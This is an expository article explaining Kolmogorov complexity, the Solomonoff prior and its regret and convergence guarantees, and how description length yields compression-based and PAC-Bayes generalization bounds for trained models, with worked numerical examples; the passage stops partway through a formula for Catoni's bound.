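# The Solomonoff prior in generalization bounds, and whether Kolmogorov complexity can tell noise from structure

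## What do description length and generalization mean?

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information a single object contains. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints the object. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s, and it grew into the field of algorithmic information theory.

Machine-learning researchers have used description length to study why a model that fits its training examples should also do well on new ones, which is called generalization. One of their tools is the Solomonoff prior, which assigns each program a weight that halves with every added bit of length. Other researchers ask whether description length can separate a pattern from noise, since a page of coin flips and a page of intricate computer code may both need long programs. Both lines of work rely on a few definitions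 and short proofs.

### Programs and their lengths

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program written for any other computer, given a suitable interpreter. Most everyday programming languages would qualify if they had unlimited memory. Formal treatments use Turing machines, which are idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, number all such machines T1, T2 and so on. Their universal machine reads a number i, then a program y, and outputs what Ti would output on y.

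Programs here are strings of bits that must be self-delimiting, meaning that the machine can tell from the bits alone where a program ends. This works if no halting program is the beginning of another, a property called prefix-freeness. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give an example of a prefix-free code that writes 1 as 0, 2 as 10, 3 as 110 and 4 as 111. The message 1421 becomes 0111100, which a reader can split from left to right in only one way. If the code words were 0 and 00, the message 00 could be one word or two.

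Once we have fixed a universal machine, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the number of bits in the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x and then halts. If programs can also read a second string y as input, the shortest one that prints x may be shorter, and its length is called the conditional complexity K(x|y). If y is x itself, a short program that copies its input is enough.

Ten thousand ones in a row have low complexity, because "print 1 ten thousand times" is a short program. A string that looks random can also have low complexity. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (Landsman, 2026) gives an example of about fifty digits that look random but are the digits of π after the first million, which a short program can compute.

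There is also a ceiling. A program can always carry the string verbatim, so for a string of n bits

K(x) ≤ n + 2 log2 n + c,

where c is the fixed cost of a print instruction. The middle term pays for announcing the string's length, so that the program is self-delimiting. For a million-bit string it comes to about 40 bits.

### Why a code length acts as a probability

Kraft's inequality limits how many short words a prefix-free code can have. If the words have lengths l1, l2 and so on, then

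2^-l1 + 2^-l2 + … ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose we flip a fair coin forever and record the results as bits. The sequence starts with a particular word of length l with probability 2^-l. No sequence can start with two different code words, since one would then be the beginning of the other. The events are therefore mutually exclusive, and their probabilities add up to at most 1. In the four-word code above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, a prefix-free code with those lengths exists.

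So the number 2^-l behaves like a probability. It is positive, and the total never exceeds 1. One can also go the other way and turn any probability distribution P into a prefix-free code that spends −log2 P(x) bits on the outcome x, rounded up. An outcome with probability 1/8 gets three bits. Since shortest programs form a prefix-free code, Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2002), in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, read 2^-K(x) as a probability distribution over all strings, one that favours the simple ones. (Strictly, the total falls short of 1, and one can assign the remainder to "no output".)

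### Most strings have no short description

Fewer than one string in 2^c can be shortened by c bits or more. The proof needs only Kraft's inequality and some counting.

A program that shortens an n-bit string by at least c bits has at most n − c bits, so it takes up at least 2^-(n−c) of the total weight of 1. Programs for longer strings also take up some of that weight, so fewer than 2^(n−c) programs can shorten n-bit strings this much. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n−c) of the 2^n strings of n bits, or less than one in 2^c, can be shortened by at least c bits.

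Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of a given length have a complexity more than 10 bits below that length, and fewer than one in a million have a complexity more than 20 bits below it. These bounds hold for any machine and any string length. A million fair coin flips will therefore almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits or slightly above. In algorithmic information theory, such strings are called random.

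Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the argument also works as a statistical test. Suppose somebody claims that a string records fair coin flips, and someone finds a program that outputs it and is 20 bits shorter than the string. Either something with a chance below one in a million has happened, or the string did not come from a fair coin. The reason for suspicion is the short program rather than the string's probability, since a fair coin is equally likely to produce any string of a given length, including all zeros.

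### What changing the machine does

K depends on the choice of universal machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines, U and V, there is an interpreter that lets U run V's programs. U prints x when given this interpreter followed by V's shortest program for x, so the complexity of x on U is at most its complexity on V plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with the machines swapped. The two values therefore differ by at most a fixed number of bits, called the invariance constant, which depends on the two machines but not on x.

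*The Limits of Mathematics* shows how large such constants can be. In it, Chaitin writes out a universal machine in full, in a dialect of the programming language LISP. On that machine, the complexity of a string is at most twice its length plus 140 bits. A more economical encoding lowers this bound to the length, plus the complexity of the length, plus 441 bits. Those 441 bits are negligible for a file of a million bits but almost nine times the length of a 50-bit string. Grünwald and Vitányi accordingly treat the theory as one about growing strings, in which the exact complexity of one short string means little. Researchers still dispute whether the freedom to choose a machine undermines K as an objective measure of simplicity.

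### K has upper bounds but no algorithm

No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. Then a second program could use it to check all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least one million bits. The K-calculator and the search loop might take 10,000 bits together, and specifying the number one million would take about 40 more. A program of about 10,040 bits would then print a string that has no program shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. If the calculator were larger, a higher target would lead to the same contradiction. The argument is related to Berry's paradox, in which "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty words" is itself a description in fewer than twenty words.

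In principle, we can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel, one step at a time, and keeping the shortest one that has printed x so far. The length of that program can only fall, and it eventually reaches K(x). But we can't be sure when it has, because at any moment some shorter programs will still be running, and no general method decides which of them will ever halt (Turing's halting problem).

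In practice, people estimate K with an ordinary compression program such as gzip. The compressed file and the decompressor together describe the original, so their combined length is an upper bound on K. Lower bounds for particular strings are much harder to get, because a failed search for a short program does little to prove that none exists. Landsman proves Chaitin's theorem that every consistent and sufficiently strong system of axioms has a limit C such that it cannot prove "K(x) > C" for any string x, although the inequality is true of infinitely many strings.

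### One string or a whole source

Claude Shannon's entropy, from 1948, also counts bits, but it belongs to a source of messages and not to any one message. For a source that emits x with probability P(x), the entropy is

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log2 P(x),

and the best prefix-free code for that source needs on average between H(P) and H(P) + 1 bits per message. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47.

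Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity can differ greatly for a single message. Grünwald and Vitányi consider a source that can send only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, yet each message could be a string of enormous complexity. Conversely, if a fair coin produces a thousand zeros in a row, Shannon's code for that source uses 1,000 bits, as it would for any other sequence of a thousand flips, while a very short program can generate the string. Kolmogorov found the probabilistic definition convincing for messages such as a stream of congratulatory telegrams. He doubted that it could apply to the information in a novel, because it is unclear what the population of possible novels would be.

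Kolmogorov complexity and Shannon entropy agree on average if the source is simple. If a program can compute the source's distribution P, the average of K(x) over its messages is at least the entropy H(P), and exceeds it by at most K(P), the complexity of the source, plus a constant. For n tosses of a coin with a simple bias, K(P) grows only logarithmically with n, so the excess per toss shrinks towards zero.

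### Two-part codes

A two-part code describes data by first giving a model and then encoding the data with the model's help. For example, a string of 1,000 bits might contain 100 ones scattered without any pattern, and the receiver might already know its length. The first part of the code gives the number of ones, which takes about 10 bits. The second part gives the string's position in a list of all 1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones. The list has roughly 6 × 10^139 entries, so the position takes 465 bits. The total is about 475 bits instead of 1,000.

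Other models divide the description length differently. "Any string of 1,000 bits" takes very few bits to state, but the second part then needs the full 1,000 bits. A model that allows only this one string needs no second part, because the first part already specifies the whole string. If the hundred ones all came at the front, a model that only counts them would be a poor choice, because "100 ones, then 900 zeros" takes far fewer than 475 bits.

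In 1978, Jorma Rissanen turned this idea into a statistical method called the minimum description length principle. It selects the theory for which the two parts together are shortest, and it replaces K with code lengths that a computer can calculate.

### Risk on the sample and risk on new data

A spam filter, for example, takes an email and outputs "spam" or "not spam". A filter with all its settings fixed is a hypothesis. The sample is a set of, say, 1,000 correctly labeled emails, drawn independently from the same stream of mail that the filter will later classify. A loss function scores each answer, here 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.

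The empirical risk is the average loss on the sample. If the filter gets 50 of the 1,000 emails wrong, its empirical risk is 5%. The expected risk is the average loss over the whole stream, which here is the probability of a mistake on a new email. The user cares about the expected risk, but nobody can compute it without knowing the distribution of all mail. Most learning methods therefore look for a hypothesis with low empirical risk, as *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph* (2026) notes.

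Empirical risk is a good estimate of expected risk for a filter chosen before seeing the sample. If the filter's true error rate is 5%, its error rate on 1,000 emails will typically be within about a percentage point of that. This may no longer hold after training, because training selects a hypothesis for its success on that same sample. If 1,024 filters each label ten emails by coin flip, on average one of them will get all ten right. That filter's empirical risk is zero, but its expected risk is still 50%.

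*Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) defines the generalization gap as expected risk minus empirical risk, and overfitting as the case where that gap becomes large. An extreme example is a spam filter that stores the 1,000 training emails with their labels in a table and answers "not spam" to everything else. It makes no mistakes on the training emails, but if half of all mail is spam and new emails rarely repeat old ones, it is wrong on about half of new emails.

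A two-part code counts the bits needed to describe such a table. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who both have the inputs. Alice sends Bob the labels by sending a hypothesis and then any corrections it needs. Sending 1,000 labels directly takes 1,000 bits. The table needs a bit for every label, plus more bits to recognize the emails, so it saves nothing. Suppose a filter that looks for a few telltale words fits into 50 characters, or 400 bits, and makes 50 mistakes. Listing those mistakes takes about 293 more bits, for a total of about 693.

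## How does Solomonoff induction weight programs, and what does it guarantee?

Ray Solomonoff wanted to calculate the probability of each possible next symbol in a sequence, given the symbols so far. A two-part code commits to one hypothesis, but he wanted to use every hypothesis that a computer can run and give those with short programs more influence. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) bases the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it.

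Solomonoff's 1964 paper offered four models, left open whether the first was equivalent to the other three, and by its own account contained few rigorous results. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, describe some of the early difficulties. If every binary string of length n gets the weight 2^-n, the weights for each length add up to 1, so the total over all lengths is infinite. Solomonoff's first report, from 1960, dealt with this by an ad hoc discount for longer strings. Another difficulty is that a probability based only on the shortest program is always a power of two, such as 1/2 or 1/4, so it cannot equal 10%.

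Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, developed a rigorous framework in his 1971 dissertation, which appeared in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010). He was mainly interested in complexity and randomness, but his definitions also fixed Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

### Coin flips as programs

The modern definition uses a monotone machine. This is a Turing machine that reads a stream of input bits, writes a stream of output bits, and cannot erase anything it has written. It need not halt. Suppose a universal machine of this kind gets its input from fair coin flips. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, writes it as

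M(x) = Σ 2^-|p|,

where |p| is the length of p, and the sum runs over the minimal programs for x. A program is minimal if the machine has printed x after reading all of it, but not after reading only a beginning of it. No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so by Kraft's inequality the sum is at most 1. The sum also counts long programs as well as short ones, and it can take values other than powers of two.

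A toy machine, which is far from universal, shows how this works. If its first input bit is 0, it prints zeros forever. If its input starts with 10, it copies the rest to the output. If its input starts with 11, it prints nothing. The minimal programs that print 000 are 0 and 10000, so M(000) = 1/2 + 1/32, or about 0.531. Similarly, M(0000) = 1/2 + 1/64, or about 0.516.

The predicted probability that x continues with a 0 is M(x0)/M(x). After 000, the toy machine gives another 0 a probability of 0.516/0.531, or about 97%. After ten zeros, the probability of a 1 is 1 in 4,098.

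### Why the probabilities can fall short of one

On the toy machine, the output starts with 0 with probability 5/8 and with 1 with probability 1/8. With the remaining probability of 1/4, the input starts with 11 and the machine produces no output. The function M that gives these probabilities is a semimeasure, which means that M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x) and that M of the empty string is at most 1. For an ordinary probability distribution, the first inequality would be an equality.

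A universal machine also has programs that print x and then compute forever without printing another bit. We can't leave them out because of the halting problem. But we can approximate M(x) from below, as we can approximate K(x) from above, by running all programs in parallel and adding up the weights of the minimal ones that have printed x so far. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). A function that a program can approximate from below in this way is called semicomputable.

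The theory uses semimeasures rather than proper, computable probability distributions because, as Levin notes, no computable distribution can be universal for all the others. (This is closely related to Putnam's diagonal argument, which constructs for any computable predictor a computable sequence that it never learns.) *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy* compares this to the theory of computation, where a universal machine exists only because we allow programs that never halt. No computer could list all the programs that always halt and leave out the rest.

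Solomonoff disliked the missing probability and preferred to rescale the probabilities of the two continuations at each step so that they add up to 1. Hutter points out that the rescaled version is a true probability distribution but is no longer semicomputable. A program can still produce estimates that converge to it, but they may go down as well as up.

### The prior as a mixture of predictors

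The coin-flip definition appears to involve only deterministic programs, but M is also a weighted average of probabilistic predictors. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show this in a few lines. Number all monotone machines T1, T2 and so on. The universal machine first reads a self-delimiting code for a number i, and then runs Ti on the rest of the input. If the code for i has Li bits, the coin flips produce it with probability 2^-Li. The flips that come after it are still fair and independent. Write νi(x) for the probability that Ti, fed with coin flips, produces an output beginning with x. Adding up the cases gives

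M(x) = w1 ν1(x) + w2 ν2(x) + …, where wi = 2^-Li.

Each νi is a semicomputable semimeasure, and Levin proved that the list contains every semicomputable semimeasure. A machine can imitate any of them by reading its coin flips as the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1. To imitate a coin that lands heads one time in ten, the machine prints "heads" if the number is below 0.1 and "tails" otherwise, then divides the chosen interval in the same proportions for the next output. For a general semimeasure ν, the machine gives each string x a piece of the interval and enlarges that piece whenever its estimate of ν(x) goes up.

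The mixture M includes every forecasting method that a computer can run, whether its predictions are definite or probabilistic. Each method ν has a weight of at least 2^-K(ν), up to a constant factor, where K(ν) is the complexity of ν. According to *Universal Learning Theory* (2011), a mixture with weights of exactly 2^-K(ν) agrees with M up to a constant factor. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) reports that every universal mixture is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. Choosing a universal machine therefore amounts to choosing the weights.

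### Dominance and the regret bound

All the terms in the mixture are positive or zero, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term:

M(x) ≥ wi νi(x) for every string x.

This property is called dominance. It looks almost too simple to be useful, but most of the theory's guarantees follow from it.

We can compare predictors by their log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the symbol that came next loses −log2 p bits, which is the code length for that symbol before rounding up. The loss is zero when p = 1. When we add the losses over a sequence x, the probabilities multiply inside the logarithm, so the total loss of a predictor ν is −log2 ν(x).

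The regret of the mixture is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of some other predictor. For a predictor νi with weight wi,

regret = −log2 M(x) + log2 νi(x) = log2 (νi(x)/M(x)) ≤ log2 (1/wi).

The last step uses dominance, which bounds the mixture's extra loss relative to any predictor in it. For a predictor with weight 2^-1,000, the bound is 1,000 bits in total, however long the sequence is. Over a billion symbols, that is at most a millionth of a bit per symbol.

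We can check this on the toy machine, whose copying rule has weight 1/4 and produces fair coin flips. On the sequence 0001, a fair-coin predictor loses 4 bits and the mixture loses 6, since M(0001) = 1/64. The 2-bit difference is exactly log2 4. On the sequence 0000, the rule that always prints zeros, which has weight 1/2, loses nothing. The mixture loses 0.96 bits, just under the limit of 1 bit for that weight.

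The mixture updates its weights by Bayes' rule as data come in. After data x, the weight of νi becomes wi νi(x)/M(x). After 000, the always-zero rule has 16/17 of the weight and the copying rule has 1/17. If the next bit is 1, the always-zero rule's weight drops to 0 and the copying rule's rises to 1.

Ebtekar and colleagues stress that the bound requires no assumptions about where the data come from. It holds even if an adversary picks the sequence. However, the bound doesn't guarantee that any predictor does well, and if they all do badly on a sequence, the mixture will too. The bound is also weak for short sequences. A predictor that needs a million-bit program might be excellent, but over the first thousand symbols a limit of a million extra bits is useless, because a fair-coin predictor would lose only a thousand bits in total.

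### The coding theorem

M(x) adds up the weights of all programs for x, while Kolmogorov complexity considers only the shortest. How different are they?

For finite objects, the answer is hardly at all. Feed coin flips to a universal machine with self-delimiting programs, and let m(x) be the probability that it prints exactly x and halts. Levin's coding theorem, as *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states it, is that

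K(x) = −log2 m(x), up to a constant that does not depend on x.

One direction of the theorem is immediate, because the shortest program alone contributes 2^-K(x), so m(x) is at least that large. The other direction is more surprising, because it rules out strings that have many long programs but no short one. For example, if a string has about a million programs of 100 bits each, their combined weight is roughly 2^20 × 2^-100 = 2^-80, and the theorem implies that the string also has a program of about 80 bits, plus the constant. We can construct this program by approximating m from below and assigning code words as the estimates rise, giving shorter words to strings with more weight. Kraft's inequality ensures that enough code words are available. A fixed decoder can repeat the procedure to find the string for a given code word.

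For the sequence version M, the match is slightly looser. Let Km(x) be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Gács and Vitányi give the relation, which holds up to constants, as

Km(x) − 2 log2 Km(x) ≤ −log2 M(x) ≤ Km(x).

When Km(x) is a million bits, the gap is at most about 40 bits.

Hutter warns against assuming that 2^-K(x) predicts as well as M. A constant of even a few bits can outweigh the difference between a next symbol of 0 and a next symbol of 1. The proofs about prediction also need probabilities that multiply exactly from one symbol to the next, which M provides but 2^-K(x) does not.

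### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

The regret bound compares predictors with each other, but Solomonoff also wanted to know whether his predictions would approach the true probabilities. In *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, he recalls that he found a suitable criterion early on but couldn't prove that his method met it. In 1968 he reviewed a manuscript in which David Willis made the system rigorous and proved a weaker result about average ratios of probabilities. Solomonoff strengthened that result and published his theorem in 1978.

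Suppose a source μ generates a sequence of bits at random, and some program can compute its probabilities. At each step, compare the probability that M gives to a 0 with the true probability, and square the difference. The theorem says that the expected total of these squared errors, over the whole infinite sequence, satisfies

E Σ (M(0 | past) − μ(0 | past))² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ) + c.

The factor ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35, and c depends on the universal machine but not on μ.

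The proof averages the regret bound over the sequences that μ produces, so the average regret of M against μ is at most K(μ) plus a constant. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected number of extra bits lost by predicting with M when the data come from μ. Because log losses add up, the divergence is a sum with one term for each step. Pinsker's inequality limits the squared error at each step to ln 2 / 2 times that step's divergence in bits. For example, if the true probability is 0.1 and the prediction is 0.2, the squared error is 0.01 and the divergence is about 0.053 bits, which gives a limit of 0.018.

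If K(μ) is 100 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 35, ignoring the constant. Each error larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so we should expect fewer than 3,500 such errors in an infinite sequence.

The theorem requires a computable source, and its bound applies to an average over the sequences that source produces. The predictions converge with probability 1, so there can still be exceptional sequences where they don't. The theorem also doesn't specify when the errors will happen. Solomonoff wrote that the errors must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of symbols, but Gács and Vitányi add that this requires the expected error to decline smoothly. Otherwise, large errors can keep occurring at ever longer intervals while the total stays finite.

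Errors can grow again when the subject changes. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff imagines a system that has answered many algebra questions, until its errors are small, and then suddenly gets questions about linguistics. The theorem still holds, but μ must now be a source that covers both subjects. The program for that source is much longer, so the bound allows more errors.

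Levin calculates that after a long run of n zeros, the prior typically assigns a probability of around 1/n to the next symbol being a 1. After 10,000 years of daily sunrises, the chance of no sunrise tomorrow would be about 1 in 3,650,000. Levin adds that this figure would be right only if the run of sunrises were all we knew about the Sun.

Since M is not computable, any real predictor can at best approximate it. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies how much this weakens the guarantee for a predictor whose average loss, on data drawn from the mixture itself, is η bits above the minimum. Averaged over sources according to their prior weights, the total squared error grows by an amount of order η. For a single source of weight w, however, it can grow by order η/w, which is about a million when η is a thousandth of a bit and w is 2^-30.

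In the worst case, the predictions are degraded only after an opening that is very improbable under the mixture. This barely changes the average loss under the mixture, because the opening rarely occurs. But if a source always produces that opening, every degraded prediction adds fully to the loss on that source.

### What noise costs

So far the guarantees have been about how quickly the mixture catches up with a better predictor. Even the best predictor has losses if the source is random. When the data come from μ, the average loss of any predictor ρ is

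H(μ) + D(μ‖ρ),

where H(μ) is the entropy of the source and D(μ‖ρ) is the divergence between the source and the predictor. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only for a predictor that uses the true probabilities. So no predictor can have an average loss below the entropy.

If a coin lands heads one time in ten, a predictor that knows the bias loses 3.32 bits on each head and 0.152 bits on each tail. Over a million flips, with 100,000 heads and 900,000 tails, it loses about 332,000 plus 137,000 bits, or 469,000 in total, which is the entropy of the million flips. The loss on an actual run will typically be within a thousand bits or so of that figure. No other predictor, including the Solomonoff mixture, can do better on average, but by the regret bound the mixture loses at most K(μ) bits more, plus a constant.

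Suppose, for illustration, that K(μ) and the constant come to 100 bits together. The average losses, in bits, are then:

| Predictor | 1,000 flips | 1,000,000 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a fair coin | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Assumes 20% heads | 522 | 521,928 |
| Knows the coin lands heads 10% of the time | 469 | 468,996 |
| Solomonoff mixture, at most | 569 | 469,096 |

The 469,000 bits of loss come from noise, and they grow in proportion to the number of flips. The 100 bits are the loss from learning the source's structure, which here means that the flips are independent and have a bias of one in ten. This loss has a fixed limit, so it can be up to 18% of the mixture's total after a thousand flips but only 0.02% after a million. A predictor with the wrong bias loses an extra 0.053 bits per flip indefinitely.

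A predictor with the whole run of flips stored in its program would lose nothing on that run. However, its program would typically need about 469,000 bits, roughly the Kolmogorov complexity of such a string, so its weight in the mixture would be about 2^-469,000. The regret bound then guarantees only that the mixture loses at most about 469,000 bits, the same bound we already had from predicting the flips one by one.

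The bias may also be a number that has no short description, or that no program can compute. The convergence theorem then gives a poor bound or none, but the regret bound still helps. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the bias from the flips so far, giving heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. On any sequence of n flips, its log loss exceeds that of the best fixed bias by at most log2(n + 1) bits, or about 20 bits for a million flips. The rule has a short program, so the mixture does nearly as well. In this case the number of bits needed for structure grows with n, but only logarithmically. Going from a million flips to a billion adds about 10 bits for structure, while the number needed for noise becomes a thousand times larger.

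In an example from Gács and Vitányi, the even-numbered bits of a sequence are the binary digits of π and the odd-numbered bits are random. The mixture's predictions approach 1/2 for the random bits and certainty for the digits of π. Over the first million bits, the mixture's expected log loss is about 500,000 bits, plus at most a constant and the length of a short program that computes π and alternates its digits with coin flips.

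## How does a prior over programs become a generalization bound?

Solomonoff's mixture never stops learning, but engineers usually train a spam filter or a neural network once and then use it with fixed settings. They want to know how often it will be wrong on new data. Weights of 2^-L, where L is the length of a hypothesis's description, also lead to a bound for this case. Under this countable-hypothesis bound, the expected risk of a hypothesis is at most its empirical risk plus a complexity penalty that grows with L. Hypotheses are countable if they can be listed one by one, as programs can. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a short proof using Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound.

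### One hypothesis, chosen in advance

Suppose someone picks a hypothesis h before seeing any data. Write R(h) for its expected risk and R̂(h) for its empirical risk on n independent examples, and let Δ be the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss. Hoeffding's inequality says that, for any t > 0,

the probability that R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t is at most exp(−2nt²/Δ²).

For error rates, Δ is 1. If a spam filter is fixed in advance and then labels a sample of 1,000 emails, the chance that its true error rate is five or more percentage points above its error rate on the sample is at most e^-5, or about 0.7%.

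The inequality doesn't apply directly to a trained filter. Training picks the filter using all 1,000 emails, so its losses on those emails are no longer independent of each other.

### Sharing out the risk of failure

The union bound avoids this problem. It guarantees that the probability of at least one of several bad events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If that sum is small, probably none of the hypotheses has a misleading empirical risk, so it doesn't matter which one training selects.

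With infinitely many hypotheses, we can't allow each of them the same probability of failure. Instead we choose a total, δ, which might be 5%, and give each hypothesis h the share P(h)δ. The weights P(h) are positive numbers that add up to at most 1. Setting exp(−2nt²/Δ²) equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives each hypothesis its own margin. The probabilities of failure then add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

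R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The smaller a hypothesis's weight, the less often its bound is allowed to fail, and so the wider the margin it needs.

We can apply the bound to the 1,024 filters that label ten emails by coin flip. With equal weights, ln(1/P(h)) is ln 1,024, or 6.9, and the penalty at δ = 5% is 0.70. For the filter that happens to get all ten right, the bound on the true error rate is 70%. The true rate is 50%, so the bound holds but is useless.

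### From weights to file sizes

Now let P(h) = 2^-K(h|A), where A is the architecture of the network, meaning the layout of its layers and connections. Kraft's inequality ensures that these weights add up to at most 1, and by the coding theorem they match the Solomonoff prior up to a constant factor. The bound becomes

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √( (K(h|A) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The factor ln 2 converts bits to natural logarithms. Wilson also includes in A the script that loads and runs the network, since it doesn't depend on the data. Choices that depend on the data must go into the description of h. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) do this in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* for the settings they tune, which adds only a few bits. For example, picking the best of 1,024 settings adds 10 bits.

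Nobody can compute K(h|A), but the inequality stays true if we replace it with something larger. Any file from which a fixed program can rebuild the network will do. If the file has C bits, then

K(h|A) ≤ C + 2 log2 C + a constant.

The logarithmic term again accounts for stating the file's length, and is about 31 bits for a 5,000-byte (40,000-bit) file. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) suggest using a fixed 72 bits instead in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, which is enough to state the length of any file up to 2^72 bits.

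The bound can also be stated without K. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* that any prefix-free compression scheme defines a prior, which gives weight 2^-L to a hypothesis that the scheme describes in L bits. The bound then holds with L in place of K and has no unknown constant.

Networks can be treated as a countable set, even though their weights are nominally real numbers, because a computer can store only finitely many values for each weight. Storing every weight in full gives a useless bound, since a network with a million 32-bit weights would have a penalty of 13.6 at 60,000 examples, and an error rate can't exceed 1. For a useful bound, the network has to be compressible. If the compression loses some detail, the bound applies to the compressed network, and R̂(h) must be that network's error rate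 on the sample.

### Some numbers

Take the 5,000-byte model with δ = 5%. The file contributes 40,000 × ln 2 = 27,726 to the numerator under the square root, the length term adds 21 and ln(1/δ) adds 3, for a total of 27,750. With 60,000 training examples the penalty is

√(27,750 / 120,000) ≈ 0.48,

and with a million examples it is about 0.12. A model that gets 2% of its training examples wrong would therefore have a guaranteed error rate of at most 50% in the first case and 14% in the second. Halving the penalty takes four times as many examples or a file a quarter of the size.

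The 400-bit spam filter with 50 mistakes on 1,000 emails has a penalty of 0.38, so its error rate on new mail is at most 43%. This bound is only slightly better than the 50% error rate of a coin flip. If the filter made the same share of mistakes on 100,000 emails, the bound would be 8.8%.

Suppose a network memorizes n random training labels, drawn from k equally likely classes. Listing the labels takes n log2 k bits, and almost no such lists have a much shorter description. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) use this fact in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* to prove that, if n is large, then with high probability no classifier whose description is much shorter than n log2 k bits can fit the labels appreciably better than guessing. Memorizing 60,000 random labels in ten classes takes about 199,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes.

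Since n log2 k bits is n ln k in natural units, n cancels out of the penalty:

√(n ln k / 2n) = √(ln k / 2).

The result is 0.59 for two classes, where guessing has an error rate of 0.5, and 1.07 for ten classes, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. More data doesn't help, because each new example adds another label to memorize.

Part of the excess over chance comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is not exact. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) describes a sharper version that uses binomial probabilities. A hypothesis with true error rate ε gets all n training examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to P(h)δ gives the bound ε ≤ 1 − (P(h)δ)^(1/n) for a hypothesis that makes no training mistakes. For memorized labels, P(h) is about k^-n, so the bound is almost exactly 1 − 1/k, the error rate of guessing.

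| Hypothesis with no training mistakes | Examples | Hoeffding version | Binomial version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000-byte model | 60,000 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 5,000-byte model | 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Memorized random labels, 2 classes | any large number | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Memorized random labels, 10 classes | any large number | 1.07 | 0.90 |

The short model and the memorizing model could have the same architecture. Rademacher complexity measures how well a whole class of hypotheses can fit random labels, so bounds based on it don't distinguish between the two models. Wilson notes that if the class contains networks that can memorize anything, such a bound is uninformative for every network in the class.

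### Bounds for a distribution over hypotheses

Small changes to a trained network's weights often have little effect on its accuracy. Suppose the last bits of 1,000 weights make no difference to accuracy. Then 2^1,000 different files describe equally accurate networks, and specifying one of them exactly wastes 1,000 bits.

PAC-Bayes bounds recover those bits. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) David McAllester introduced them in the late 1990s. They apply to a distribution Q over hypotheses, from which the user draws one at random to make a prediction. Lotfi and colleagues give this version for error rates, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

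average R(h) ≤ average R̂(h) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) ),

where both averages are over hypotheses drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same draws, has taken the place of ln(1/P(h)).

Lotfi and colleagues explain the change with a coding argument called "bits back". The divergence equals H(Q,P) − H(Q), where H(Q,P) is the average number of bits needed to name a hypothesis from Q with a code designed for P, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q. If any of 2^1,000 files will do, a sender can use 1,000 bits of another message to choose which one to send, and the receiver can recover those bits from the choice. If naming each file takes 40,000 bits, the net length is 39,000 bits.

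If Q puts all its probability on one hypothesis h, its entropy is zero and KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)). The PAC-Bayes bound is then slightly weaker than the countable-hypothesis bound. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* compares two bounds on a divergence between the empirical and expected error rates, and finds that the PAC-Bayes one is looser by ln(2√n)/n, where n is the number of examples. The difference is 0.03 for 100 examples and 0.0001 for 60,000.

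There is also a version due to Olivier Catoni, which Ebtekar and colleagues quote. For losses between 0 and 1, its penalty is

λ/8n + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ,

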